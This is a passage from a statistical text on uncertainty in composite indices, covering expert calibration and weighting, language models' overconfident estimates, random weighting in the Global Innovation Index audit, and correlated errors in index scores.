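4. Parts of equal width should therefore have equal probabilities, which makes the distribution uniform.

A related argument uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a draw from a distribution is. For a distribution with density f(x), the entropy is −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that people should choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what they know, because choosing any other would mean assuming something they don't know. That distribution is uniform if they know only the lower and upper limits, and normal if they know only the mean and standard deviation.

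Both arguments are flawed because "equal width" depends on the scale. Suppose an analyst knows only that severe floods hit a town somewhere between once every 10 years and once every 100 years on average. A uniform distribution for the average gap between floods gives an expected 2.6 floods per century. The analyst could also express the same limits as an annual frequency of 0.01 to 0.1. A uniform distribution for the frequency gives an expected 5.5 floods per century, more than twice as many. For continuous quantities, the distribution that maximises entropy also changes with the scale.

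Jaynes replied that the problem itself can sometimes determine the right scale. If an analyst knows so little that a change of units should make no difference, the distribution should be log-uniform. This works for the floods, because if the gap has a log-uniform distribution, so does the frequency, and both give 3.9 floods per century. But the analyst has to supply a further premise about which changes should make no difference.

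The scale on which an expert reasoned is a good guide to the distribution for their estimate. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes how the engineer Martin Hellman estimates the chance of nuclear war. He starts with 1 per cent per day, which is clearly too high, and one in a million per year, which he considers clearly too low. He then moves each bound inwards by factors of ten until he can no longer easily rule out the values between them. His own estimate is 1 per cent per year, to within an order of magnitude. If that means 0.1 to 10 per cent, a uniform distribution has a mean of about 5 per cent and a log-uniform one about 2 per cent. The log-uniform fits better because Hellman reasoned in factors of ten.

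The scale hardly matters for a narrow range such as 71 to 76 per cent, so a uniform distribution is easy to defend there if the limits are real. For a wide range, the scale matters more, and most experts know more than the two limits. If they know nothing else, the analyst can keep the limits without choosing a distribution.

### How often experts' ranges contain the truth

Even a well-chosen distribution will mislead if the expert's range is too narrow. Analysts can check for this by asking experts questions from their own field whose answers the analysts know, or soon will, but the experts do not. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) explain that a well-calibrated expert who gives ten 90 per cent ranges should expect about one to miss the true value. Such an expert would have three or more misses about 7 per cent of the time, four or more about 1 per cent, and five or more only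 0.2 per cent.

Most experts do badly on such tests. Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 such questions. For about three-quarters of the experts, the pattern of hits and misses would have occurred less than 5 per cent of the time if their stated probabilities had been right.

The true proportion may be somewhat lower, because the test treats the questions as independent. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that analysts often ask about the same indicator in several regions or years. One unexpected event, such as a jump in oil prices, can make an expert get several answers wrong at once. In the worst of Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5 per cent of well-calibrated experts rejected 68 per cent. By his baseline estimates, 18 to 21 questions in three real studies carried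 as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. This weakens the evidence against individual experts but probably does not explain the overall result, since every study would need even stronger dependence than in that worst simulation.

An expert's overconfidence can matter more than the choice of distribution. Suppose the expert who gave the range of 1 to 100 belongs to a group whose 90 per cent ranges contain the truth only half the time. If the errors are lognormal, the analyst has to correct for this by making the range 2.4 times as wide on the logarithmic scale, from about 0.04 to 2,750, which raises the mean from 27 to about 3,400. The analyst should then conclude that the expert's range is of little use and look for other evidence.

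### Weighting experts by their performance

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on the test questions. He called it the classical model. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true values. The analyst compares these probabilities, p, with the observed proportions, s, over N questions:

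T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

The accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least as large as the one observed by chance. With 20 questions, an expert whose bins contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values scores 1, the maximum. An expert with 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62, and one with 5 in each bin scores about 0.00014.

Experts could do well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score that rewards narrow ones. It measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a background distribution. The analyst must again choose a scale, making the background either uniform or log-uniform. An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times information, and is zero if the accuracy falls below a cutoff. Information typically varies between experts by a factor of about three and accuracy by factors of thousands, so narrow ranges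 cannot make up for poor accuracy.

The analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' distributions. In a Monte Carlo run, the computer can pick one expert, with a probability equal to that expert's weight, and draw a value from their distribution. Averaging the experts' percentiles is easier but gives misleading results. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Cooke and colleagues describe a study in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to 200, even with equal weights.

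Testing performance weights on the same questions used to set them shows little about how well they work, because the weights are fitted to those questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore set the weights using 80 per cent of the questions in each of 33 studies and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. A result at least this strong would occur about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 42.

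Performance weights won these comparisons because their ranges were narrower. In the 49 studies, equal weights had the higher average accuracy score on the held-out questions, 0.54 against 0.43. In the earlier 33 studies, performance weights carried about twice as much information, which roughly corresponds to ranges half as wide. The combined score multiplies accuracy by information. An official who mainly fears a range that misses the true value may not want to give up accuracy for a narrower range.

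The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, eight experts received weight in at least one split of the questions, and the weights of seven ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which questions the analysts left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that the tests support the method in general but not any particular set of weights. Performance weights make sense when an analyst has ten or more good test questions that do not all depend on the same events, but equal weights are safer when there are fewer.

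### The IDEA protocol

Other methods are meant to improve the estimates before they are combined. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the IDEA method, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first make their own estimates, so that nobody simply follows the most senior person. They then compare their estimates and reasons and revise their answers privately, and the analyst combines the revised answers.

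Each expert gives four numbers for every quantity: the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The confidence figure avoids the ambiguity of an ordinary three-point estimate, but experts will state different confidence levels, so the analyst has to convert their ranges to a common level.

That conversion again depends on a distribution. Suppose an expert gives 30 and 70 as the limits, 45 as the best guess and 75 per cent as the confidence. Multiplying the distances from the best guess by 90/75 gives a 90 per cent range of 27 to 75. If each side instead follows a normal curve, the range is about 24 to 81, because the curve thins towards its tails and the range must widen more to cover the extra probability.

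According to the *Practical Guide*, the protocol makes expert judgements more accurate. Discussion can reveal a misread question or an overlooked study, but it cannot correct a mistake the whole group shares, so test questions are still useful.

### Language models as estimators

Expert panels are expensive, and a three-round panel typically takes three to four months, so researchers have begun to ask language models for estimates instead. The models' central estimates are often good, but their ranges are much too narrow.

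Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, gave one language model five expert roles and averaged the answers. These simulated panels predicted how well an AI agent had done on a cybersecurity test, given the results of other agents. With the two strongest models, the predictions had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true success rates and an average error of about 5 percentage points. Using the average of the other agents' results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. But the ranges the models gave as plausible contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the test.

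In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), Hobor, Brcic and colleagues asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for 95 per cent ranges for statistics on health, personality and jobs, which are close to the figures an index builder might need to fill in. The ranges contained the true value only 9 to 44 per cent of the time. Larger models were more accurate, but more reasoning time did not consistently improve the results. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues found that models' 99 per cent ranges contained the answer 65 per cent of the time. Companies have since released stronger models, so these figures may not hold for the latest ones.

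Language models' overconfidence resembles that of people. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. Analysts are also most likely to need an outside estimate for hard questions.

Cooke's performance weighting can also be applied to language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested such weights on panels of leading models. On one multiple-choice benchmark, the weights tied for the best accuracy and gave the best probability estimates. Multiple-choice questions are a limited test, though, because answering them doesn't require estimating how wide a range should be.

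Hobor and colleagues corrected the ranges with a method called conformal prediction. For 30 per cent of the questions, they divided each error by the width of the model's stated range, then found the multiple of the width that covered 95 per cent of the errors. If that multiple were 3, the corrected range for a new question would extend three stated widths on either side of the estimate. Coverage on the remaining questions rose to nearly 95 per cent in most cases.

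The correction works only if the new questions resemble those with known answers. An index builder who needs vaccination rates for 20 countries can calibrate a model on the countries that report them, if the others are not very different. Nobody can do the same for the probability of a kind of attack that has never happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report on such estimates, lists calibration against known outcomes as unsolved and recommends using models within a structured process like those used with human experts.

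## Drawing weights and calculation methods at random

Analysts draw weights, and even whole calculation methods, at random to find out how much a score or rank depends on the index builders' choices. They do this even though weights have no true value to estimate. The spread of results is the robustness range.

### Where the weights come from

Many analysts vary each weight around its official value. The district risk index has weights of 0.5 for hazard, 0.3 for exposure and 0.2 for vulnerability. An analyst might vary each by up to 0.1 in either direction, then divide the three draws by their total so that they add up to 1. This tests whether a small disagreement with the builders would change the result, but not a large one, such as thinking hazard deserves only 0.2, because no draw gives hazard a weight near that.

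Another approach uses weights chosen by experts. In a budget allocation, each expert distributes 100 points among the indicators. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random and uses all of that person's weights. Each set has to stay together because combining one expert's weight for hazard with another's for exposure could produce a view that nobody holds. Five experts therefore provide only five sets of weights, regardless of the number of runs.

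An analyst can also treat every set of weights that adds up to 1 as equally likely, including sets that give one indicator almost all the weight. This makes sense when nobody has proposed any weights, or when the index's builders want to know whether a ranking would hold under any weighting.

### Why rescaled draws bunch together

Random weights bunch together near equality when generated the obvious way, by drawing an independent number between 0 and 1 for each indicator and dividing each number by the total. The weights add up to 1, but they are not an even sample of all possible weights.

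With three indicators, roughly equal weights result whenever the three draws are similar, whether they are all near 0.2 or all near 0.9. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 are much rarer, because one draw has to be eight times as large as each of the others, and the two small draws therefore cannot exceed 0.125. For n indicators, the density of a set of weights is

density ∝ 1 / (largest weight)ⁿ

With three indicators, the density at equal weights is 27 times the density at a set that puts all the weight on one indicator. With seven indicators, the ratio is more than 800,000.

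| | Even sampling | Rescaled draws |
|---|---|---|
| Three indicators, one weight above 0.5 | 75 per cent of runs | 50 per cent |
| Three indicators, one weight above 0.8 | 12 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Seven indicators, one weight above 0.5 | 11 per cent | 0.14 per cent |

If an analyst draws each of an index's seven weights uniformly between 0 and 1 and then divides them by their sum, one weight will hardly ever dominate, so the ranks will look more stable than they are.

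The correction is to replace each draw u with −ln(u) before dividing by the total, which makes all sets of weights equally likely. Draws of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 become 1.61, 0.69 and 0.11, and the weights are 0.67, 0.29 and 0.04. Dividing the original draws by their total would have given 0.13, 0.31 and 0.56.

Rescaling can also break limits the analyst has set. If five weights must lie between 0.1 and 0.3, drawing each one from that range and rescaling can produce a weight as high as 0.43. A safer method is to give every indicator 0.1, divide the remaining 0.5 among them uniformly at random, and discard any set with a weight above 0.3. About 37 per cent of the sets survive, which is enough for a fast simulation.

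### A random switch between methods

The choice between min-max scaling and z-scores is categorical, so the analyst uses a random number between 0 and 1 to select a method for each run. The same approach works for missing data. If the number is below one third, the gaps are left unfilled. If it is between one third and two thirds, one imputation method fills them, and otherwise another does. A second random number might select the arithmetic or the geometric average. Varying everything together reveals combined effects. For example, a low imputed value may reduce an arithmetic average only slightly but a geometric average a lot.

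The analyst can also include averages that lie between these two. The generalised mean has an exponent p that controls how far a strength can offset a weakness:

score = (w₁I₁^p + w₂I₂^p + … + wₙIₙ^p)^(1/p)

When the exponent p is 1, the result is the arithmetic average, and as p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric average. In the OECD's example, an imaginary country with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 gets 6 when p is 1, 3.6 when p is 0.5, 2.7 when p is 0.25 and 2.1 with the geometric average. A country that scores 6 on everything gets 6 in all four cases.

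The probability of drawing each option affects the range, and giving every option the same probability is not neutral. A 90 per cent range cuts off 5 per cent of the runs at each end. If the computer picks a method in only 4 per cent of runs, that method could push a country down 30 places and hardly change the range. Analysts can cause this accidentally by listing many normalisation methods that give nearly the same result alongside a single method that gives a different one. When there are only a few combinations, it is better to calculate them all and show the result of each.

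### The audit of the Global Innovation Index

The best-known use of this approach is the yearly audit of the Global Innovation Index by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, publishes the index. The *Global Innovation Index 2026*, published on 29 September 2026, ranks 139 economies and, like earlier editions, includes a JRC audit as an appendix.

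Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*, recalculated the ranking of 139 economies 5,000 times. The index groups 78 indicators into seven pillars. Five measure inputs to innovation, such as infrastructure and research, and two measure outputs, such as patents and creative goods. Inputs and outputs each make up half of the index. The auditors let the weight of each input pillar vary between 10 and 30 per cent of its half, and that of each output pillar between 40 and 60 per cent. They kept the two halves equal, so they did not test the view that outputs should count for more than inputs.

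They also varied the treatment of missing data. WIPO leaves gaps unfilled and averages the figures an economy has, which amounts to assuming that a missing figure equals the average of the others in its group. The auditors warn that this may encourage governments not to report bad results. The alternatives were to estimate the gaps from the other indicators with a statistical model, or to fill them with the average for the most similar economies. Combining each of the three treatments with either an arithmetic or a geometric average of the pillars gave six models. Each run used one of these models with a random set of weights.

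For 85 of the 139 economies, the 90 per cent range of ranks was narrower than 10 places. Every published rank lay inside its range, and 73 per cent of economies were fewer than three places from their median rank in the simulation. Seven economies had ranges wider than 20 places:

| Economy | Published rank | Width of the 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | 62 | 21 places |
| Seychelles | 75 | 29 |
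| Botswana | 87 | 24 |
| Brunei Darussalam | 88 | 33 |
| Ghana | 101 | 21 |
| Madagascar | 120 | 26 |
| Malawi | 125 | 23 |

The audit's conclusion gives different figures. It lists five sensitive economies, including Qatar and Iran, and puts 81 per cent of economies within three places of their median. The same five names and percentage appear in WIPO's *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2024 Global Innovation Index* (2024), so they are probably left over from the year before. The figures in the results section are the ones to use.

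The ranking has become much more stable. Up to 2016, more than 40 economies had ranges wider than 20 places. Lagüera González and colleagues credit the improvement to a rule introduced that year that requires each economy to have data for at least 66 per cent of the indicators in each half of the index. Even so, 54 economies had ranges of 10 places or more in 2025. A government whose economy rises four places in a year should not assume that its policies are working. The auditors recommend checking the ranges before comparing editions.

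The auditors call the ranges confidence intervals, although they come from varying the calculation, not from sampling error. The auditors also kept several things fixed, including the choice of indicators, the normalisation and the data. One new indicator, the youth demographic dividend, favours countries with young populations, especially in Africa. Its correlation with the overall index is −0.76, and the auditors suggest removing it from the calculation and showing it as background information. None of the 5,000 runs left it out, so the ranges do not reflect the auditors' doubt about it.

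### Leaving out the method that matters most

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) scores 135 countries on how they govern artificial intelligence. It gives 60 per cent of the weight to government policy, 10 per cent to the involvement of civil society and 30 per cent to enabling conditions such as the rule of law. These weights build on those of the first edition, which the index's core team set by distributing 100 points. Team members considered the quality of the data as well as its relevance, so the low weight for civil society partly reflects poor data.

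The index was tested against a fixed list of 47 alternative rankings. Combining seven normalisation methods, three sets of weights (official, equal and random) and two types of average gives 42 of them. Four more use only the countries' ranks on each indicator, and the last compares countries in pairs.

The published ranges use far fewer rankings, starting from the 15 that combine an arithmetic average with a linear normalisation, which preserves the relative gaps between countries. Dropping each country's highest and lowest ranks leaves 13. Norway stays first throughout. The United States ranks 27th, with a range of 21st to 33rd, while China ranks 42nd (40th to 72nd) and South Africa 77th (48th to 79th). Equal weights probably cause much of this movement, because they raise civil society's share from 10 to 33 per cent.

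None of these ranges includes the geometric average, which changed the ranks more than any other choice. Adeleke and colleagues explain that they left it out because many countries have scores of zero, which sharply lower a geometric average, and because AI policy is so new that many countries have uneven profiles. They also want the ranges to match the index's assumption that a strength can offset a weakness.

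The calculation already handles zeros, which weakens the argument about them. It adds 50 to every pillar score before taking the geometric average and subtracts 50 afterwards. With the official weights, a country that scores 40 on policy, 0 on civil society and 60 on enabling conditions has an arithmetic average of 42. Its ordinary geometric average would be 0, but its adjusted one is 40.1. Although the adjusted average is quite close to the arithmetic one, it still changed the ranks most, which suggests that many countries' positions depend on whether good policy can make up for weak civil society.

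The argument about consistency is circular if the ranges are meant to test the index's assumptions. In a new field, where almost every country has gaps, a builder may have good reasons to use an arithmetic average for the official ranking, but those reasons do not show that the ranking would hold up under a different method. A builder could also argue that letting high scores offset low ones is part of what the index means, so a geometric version would measure something else. That is reasonable, but the ranges then need to be labelled as assuming an arithmetic average.

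Adeleke and colleagues describe the effect of the geometric average in their text. A reader who looks only at the table of ranges will miss it, and may compare the widths with those of the Global Innovation Index, whose auditors included the geometric average. That comparison would be meaningless because the two sets of ranges cover different sources of uncertainty.

### Can a value judgement have a probability?

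Both indices use random weights, although a weight expresses a judgement about what matters. The JRC defends this by arguing that there are many reasonable ways to build an index. Lagüera González and colleagues write that most published ranks are "representative of the plurality of scenarios" in the simulation. On this view, the percentages measure how many of the reasonable alternatives agree, not how likely a weight is to be correct.

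One objection to drawing weights at random is that no weight is true, so the percentages describe only how the analyst set up the draw. If so, a country's 90 per cent range of ranks does not mean that its true rank has a 90 per cent chance of falling within that range.

I think the objection is right about most published ranges. The JRC's reply would work if the runs represented views that people hold. If 200 innovation officials each distributed 100 points and the computer drew from their answers, "90 per cent of runs" would mean 90 per cent of those officials. But the auditors chose the limits of 10 and 30 per cent to make the range wide enough for a meaningful test, and nobody knows how many people hold the views within it.

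Even a good survey would not justify cutting off the outer 10 per cent of runs. For a measured quantity, this removes values that the evidence makes unlikely, but for weights it removes minority opinions about what matters, which are not wrong just because few people hold them.

For weights, it is usually better to agree on limits and report the full range of index values within them. This often takes no simulation, because the highest and lowest values of a weighted sum occur at the edges of what the limits allow. If each of the example district's three weights can move by 0.1 from its official value and the weights must add up to 1, the index at the district's mean scores is always between 53 and 59.

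Analysts should also keep weights apart from uncertain data. If they draw both in the same simulation, the resulting percentage is partly a belief about the district and partly a count of weightings, and nobody can say what it means. They can instead run the simulation separately for each set of weights. With the input distributions used earlier, the district's results are:

| Weights (hazard, exposure, vulnerability) | Mean index | 90 per cent range | Chance of exceeding 70 |
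|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 53 | 42.9 to 63.1 | 0.3 per cent |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (official) | 56 | 45.6 to 66.4 | 1.3 per cent |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 59 | 47.6 to 70.4 | 5.6 per cent |

The percentages within each row describe uncertainty about the district. The rows differ because of a disagreement about values, which the officials have to settle themselves.

### Counting the weightings that favour a result

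Officials often cannot agree on weights before they see the results. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, which the Finnish researchers Risto Lahdelma, Joonas Hokkanen and Pekka Salminen introduced in 1998, lets analysts compare options without asking anyone for weights. A computer draws weightings at random from all possible ones and reports the share that puts each option in each place, called the option's rank acceptability for that place.

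Suppose three districts are competing for one flood barrier, which will go to the district with the highest risk. North is the example district, with scores of 60, 40 and 70 for hazard, exposure and vulnerability. East scores 50, 70 and 45, and West scores 55 on all three. With the official weights, North has an index of 56 and the other two have 55. Sampling all weightings evenly gives these shares:

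| District | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 59 per cent | 3 per cent | 38 per cent |
| East | 41 per cent | 4 per cent | 55 per cent |
| West | 0 | 92.5 per cent | 7.5 per cent |

No set of weights puts West first, so officials can rule it out without agreeing on the weights, even though it ties for second in the official ranking.

The method also averages the weightings that put each district first, and this average is called the district's central weights. North's are 0.39 for hazard, 0.17 for exposure and 0.44 for vulnerability, and East's are 0.25, 0.57 and 0.18. The choice between the two therefore depends mostly on how much the officials care about the number of people and buildings in the flood's path. They can discuss that more easily than whether exposure deserves a weight of 0.3 or 0.35, on which few people have a firm opinion.

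Even partial agreement about the weights narrows the results. If everyone accepts that hazard should have at least as much weight as either of the other two, the computer can discard the weightings that give it less, and North's share of first places rises from 59 to 79 per cent.

These shares depend on how the builders divided up the index, and they are not probabilities that North deserves the barrier. Suppose the builders split vulnerability into two indicators, poverty and age, and every district scores the same on both as it did on vulnerability. The districts have not changed, but an even sample of four weights gives vulnerability half of the total on average, up from a third, and North's share of first places rises to 78 per cent. Uniform distributions for measured quantities have the same problem, because the answer depends on the scale. West still never comes first after the split,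 because that result holds for every weighting.

The JRC audit contains a related test that needs no probabilities. For each economy, Lagüera González and colleagues found the most favourable weights, with each pillar supplying between 5 and 20 per cent of the economy's score. They then divided that score by the best economy's score under the same weights. Only Switzerland reached the maximum of 1. Sweden reached 0.997, while Ireland and Australia reached 0.87. The official weights do not explain Ireland's distance from the top, because it would be at least 13 per cent behind the leader under any weights that the test allowed.

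### Weights and importance

All these methods vary the weights, but a weight does not show how much an indicator influences the ranking. *Ratings and Rankings*, a study by Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli, found that developers often cannot give indicators their stated importance. It illustrates the problem with a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, and gives each a weight of one third.

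*Ratings and Rankings* measures an indicator's influence by the share of the variance in the final scores that would disappear, on average, if everyone had the same value on that indicator. If the relationship is linear, this share is the square of the correlation between the indicator and the index. If the three indicators are unrelated but publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1, publications account for 78 per cent of the variance in the scores and the others for 11 per cent each. (A preprint of the study gives 1.6 per cent for each of the others, but the shares of unrelated indicators must add up to 100 per cent.) Staff differ so much in their publications that teaching and administration hardly affect who ranks highest.

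The dean could fix this by rescaling all three indicators to have the same variance. But suppose that people who do well in teaching also tend to do well in administration, with a correlation of 0.7. The squared correlation with the index is then 0.66 for teaching and for administration but only 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, despite their equal weights.

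Since 2012 the builders of the Global Innovation Index and the JRC have used weights of 0.5 or 1 to balance the influence of the indicators, and they do not present these weights as measures of importance. Two indicators, foreign investment and growth in labour productivity, still have little influence, each explaining less than 9 per cent of the variation in its subgroup's scores.

Budget allocation is a doubtful source of random weights. Experts who distribute 100 points among indicators usually think about importance, but a weighted average uses their numbers as exchange rates. An expert who gives hazard 50 points and exposure 25 has agreed, perhaps without realising it, that a two-point rise in the exposure score makes up for a one-point drop in the hazard score. If the expert would reject that exchange, the simulation is drawing on weights that don't reflect the expert's views. Analysts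 can avoid this by asking about the exchange directly, for example how much the exposure score would have to rise to make up for a 10-point drop in the hazard score.

Correlation between indicators can also narrow the robustness range. In the Global Innovation Index, a single statistical dimension captures 80 per cent of the variance in the five input pillars, and the two output pillars have a correlation of 0.88. Economies that do well on one pillar tend to do well on the others, so most weightings produce a similar order. This largely explains the index's narrow ranges, and it means that people who disagree strongly about what matters for innovation could still end up with nearly the same ranking.

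## Inputs that vary together

The range around a country's score depends on how the errors in its indicators are correlated. This is different from the correlation between pillar scores in the Global Innovation Index, where economies tend to do well or badly on every pillar at once. The district example has so far assumed that indicator errors are independent.

Suppose countries with high vaccination rates also tend to have more years of schooling. If separate surveys measure the two, an unlucky sample in one survey has no effect on the other, so the errors are independent even though the values are strongly correlated. But if a single survey measures both and its teams skip remote villages, it will probably overstate both figures, so the errors are correlated.

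An analyst can easily confuse correlated scores with correlated errors by calculating correlations from the table of country scores and entering them in the simulation. Those correlations affect how much each indicator contributes to differences between countries, as *Purely analytic composites* (2026) explains, but they are usually irrelevant to the range for one country. Imputed figures are an exception. If an analyst fills two gaps in a country's data with regional averages, the errors are the country's differences from those averages, and a country that does better than its region on vaccination may well do better on schooling too.

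### Where shared errors come from

Indicators often share a data source. In a flood index, the number of people at risk and the share of them who are poor may both come from an outdated census. One panel of experts may also score every indicator, and if its members are pessimistic, all the scores will be too low. Even separate panels may have read the same flood study. *Combining Overlapping Information* treats such shared information as the reason experts' opinions depend on one another.

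Physical events can also have a common cause. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) lists fire, flooding and vibration among the causes that can disable several parts of a machine at once. According to the paper, such failures often outweigh random ones. Suppose each of two pumps has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail in about one year in 10,000. If half of each pump's failures come from floods that disable both, both fail in about one year in 200.

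Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook inputs that vary together. Suppose a cyberattack has three steps, and half of the attackers are skilled and complete each step 80 per cent of the time, while the others manage it 20 per cent of the time. The average success rate per step is 50 per cent, and multiplying the three averages gives a 12.5 per cent chance of a complete attack. The correct figure is 26 per cent, because an attacker who completes the first step is probably skilled.

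### The district index again

In the delta-method calculation for the district, the inputs' contributions (weight times standard deviation) were 5 for hazard, 2.4 for exposure and 3 for vulnerability, and their squares added up to a variance of 39.76. Correlation adds a term for each pair of inputs:

variance = c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + 2(c₁c₂ρ₁₂ + c₁c₃ρ₁₃ + c₂c₃ρ₂₃)

Each c is a contribution and each ρ is the correlation between two errors. If all three correlations are 0.5, the extra term is 34.2 and the variance rises to 73.96.

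| Correlation between every pair of errors | Standard deviation | 90 per cent range | Chance of exceeding 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 45.6 to 66.4 | 1.3 per cent |
| 0.5 | 8.6 | 41.9 to 70.1 | 5.2 per cent |
| 1 | 10.4 | 38.9 to 73.1 | 8.9 per cent |

The mean stays at 56, so an official who looks only at the score would not notice the correlation. Correlation affects the chance of crossing the threshold of 70 much more than the width of the range. At a correlation of 0.5, the range is 36 per cent wider and the chance of exceeding 70 is four times as high.

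Negative correlations narrow the range, because one error tends to cancel another. Shared errors can also make comparisons more certain. The second district in the earlier example, with a mean of 54, scored higher than the first in 41 per cent of runs. If both scores come from the same flood model and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, that share falls to 31 per cent, because a mistake in the model moves both scores in the same direction. An analyst who simulates each district separately will therefore make the ranking look less certain than it is.

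### Why more indicators seem to give more precision

A simple formula gives the effect of correlation when every component makes the same contribution c. With p independent components, the variance is pc². There are p(p − 1)/2 pairs, and each adds 2c² times its correlation. If ρ̄ is the average correlation, the total is

variance = pc² + p(p − 1)c²ρ̄

Dividing by pc² gives the square of R, the ratio of the correct width to the width under independence:

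R² = 1 + (p − 1)ρ̄

If the contributions differ, an effective number of components replaces p. It equals the square of the contributions' sum divided by the sum of their squares. For the district this is 10.4²/39.76, or 2.72. With correlations of 0.5, R² is 1 + (2.72 − 1) × 0.5 = 1.86, so R is 1.36, which gives the 36 per cent above.

Because the formula multiplies the correlation by p − 1, a weak correlation matters more as an index gains indicators. Suppose an index is the plain average of its indicators, each indicator's error has a standard deviation of 10 points, and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3.

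| Number of indicators | Width of the 90 per cent range, assuming independence | Correct width | Coverage of the range that assumes independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.9 | 32.9 | 90 per cent |
| 4 | 16.4 | 22.7 | 77 per cent |
| 16 | 8.2 | 19.3 | 52 per cent |
| 64 | 4.1 | 18.3 | 29 per cent |

Adding indicators never narrows the range below a width of 18, because averaging removes only the error specific to each indicator. If the indicators were independent, quadrupling their number would halve the range, with no lower limit. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Here, 64 indicators are equivalent to 3.2 independent ones, and no number of them would be equivalent to more than 3.4.

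The Worldwide Governance Indicators, which score countries on six aspects of government such as control of corruption, show how hard it is to establish whether errors in different sources are independent. The World Bank assumes they are when it calculates the indicators' 90 per cent ranges, so every added source narrows the range. The number of sources grew from 12 to 31 between 1996 and 2005, which partly explains why the share of country pairs whose ranges do not overlap rose from 52 to 62 per cent. If the new sources share the errors of the old ones, the ranges are too narrow and some of those pairs only appear to be distinguishable. The Bank describes the extreme case, in which one source copies another and adds no information.

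The Bank cannot measure the correlation between errors directly, because it observes neither the true quality of government nor the errors. As an indirect test, it checked whether the ratings of four commercial risk analysts agreed more with each other than with surveys of business managers, as they should if the analysts copied one another or shared the same prejudices. For five of the six indicators, they did not. This is some evidence against copying among the analysts, but the test would miss any error that analysts and managers share, such as assuming that a fast-growing economy must be well governed. *Measuring governance* (Tarverdi and Magnusson, 2020) allowed for correlated errors within clusters of sources. This changed the indicators by statistically significant amounts, enough to alter the conclusions of two highly cited papers.

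The World Bank publishes no overall governance score, partly because many sources feed into several of its six indicators. According to *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the shared data creates correlations between the indicators, which make the margin of error of a combined score hard to estimate. The revised method also averages all of a source's questions on one aspect, so that a provider with twenty questions does not count as twenty sources.

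### A test on AI compliance scores

When all the components come from the same sample, an analyst can measure their dependence instead of guessing it. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) does this for a score that regulators or buyers might compare with a threshold. The score combines a model's accuracy, its robustness (how stable its predictions are when the inputs are disturbed) and its explainability (how much its predictions depend on the stated features). In the main example, the models predict whether loan applicants in Germany are good credit risks, and all three figures come from the same 300 applicants. If the sample happens to contain many easy cases, more than one figure may be too high.

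Their method is a paired bootstrap, which calculates all three figures from each resample of the 300 applicants. After 2,000 resamples, the spread of the combined score reflects any tendency of the three figures to rise and fall together. Drawing a separate set of applicants for each figure would amount to assuming that the figures are independent.

Sokolov and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated data, where they knew the true score. They ran each of nine scenarios 1,000 times. The scenarios differed in sample size (100 to 800 cases), the sign and strength of the correlations, and the size of the disturbance. Across the scenarios, paired 95 per cent ranges contained the true score in 94.1 to 97.1 per cent of repetitions, compared with 80.2 to 99.8 per cent for those that assumed independence. Ranges that assumed independence were too narrow when the correlations were positive,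 missing the true score up to one time in five instead of one in twenty, and too wide when the correlations were negative.

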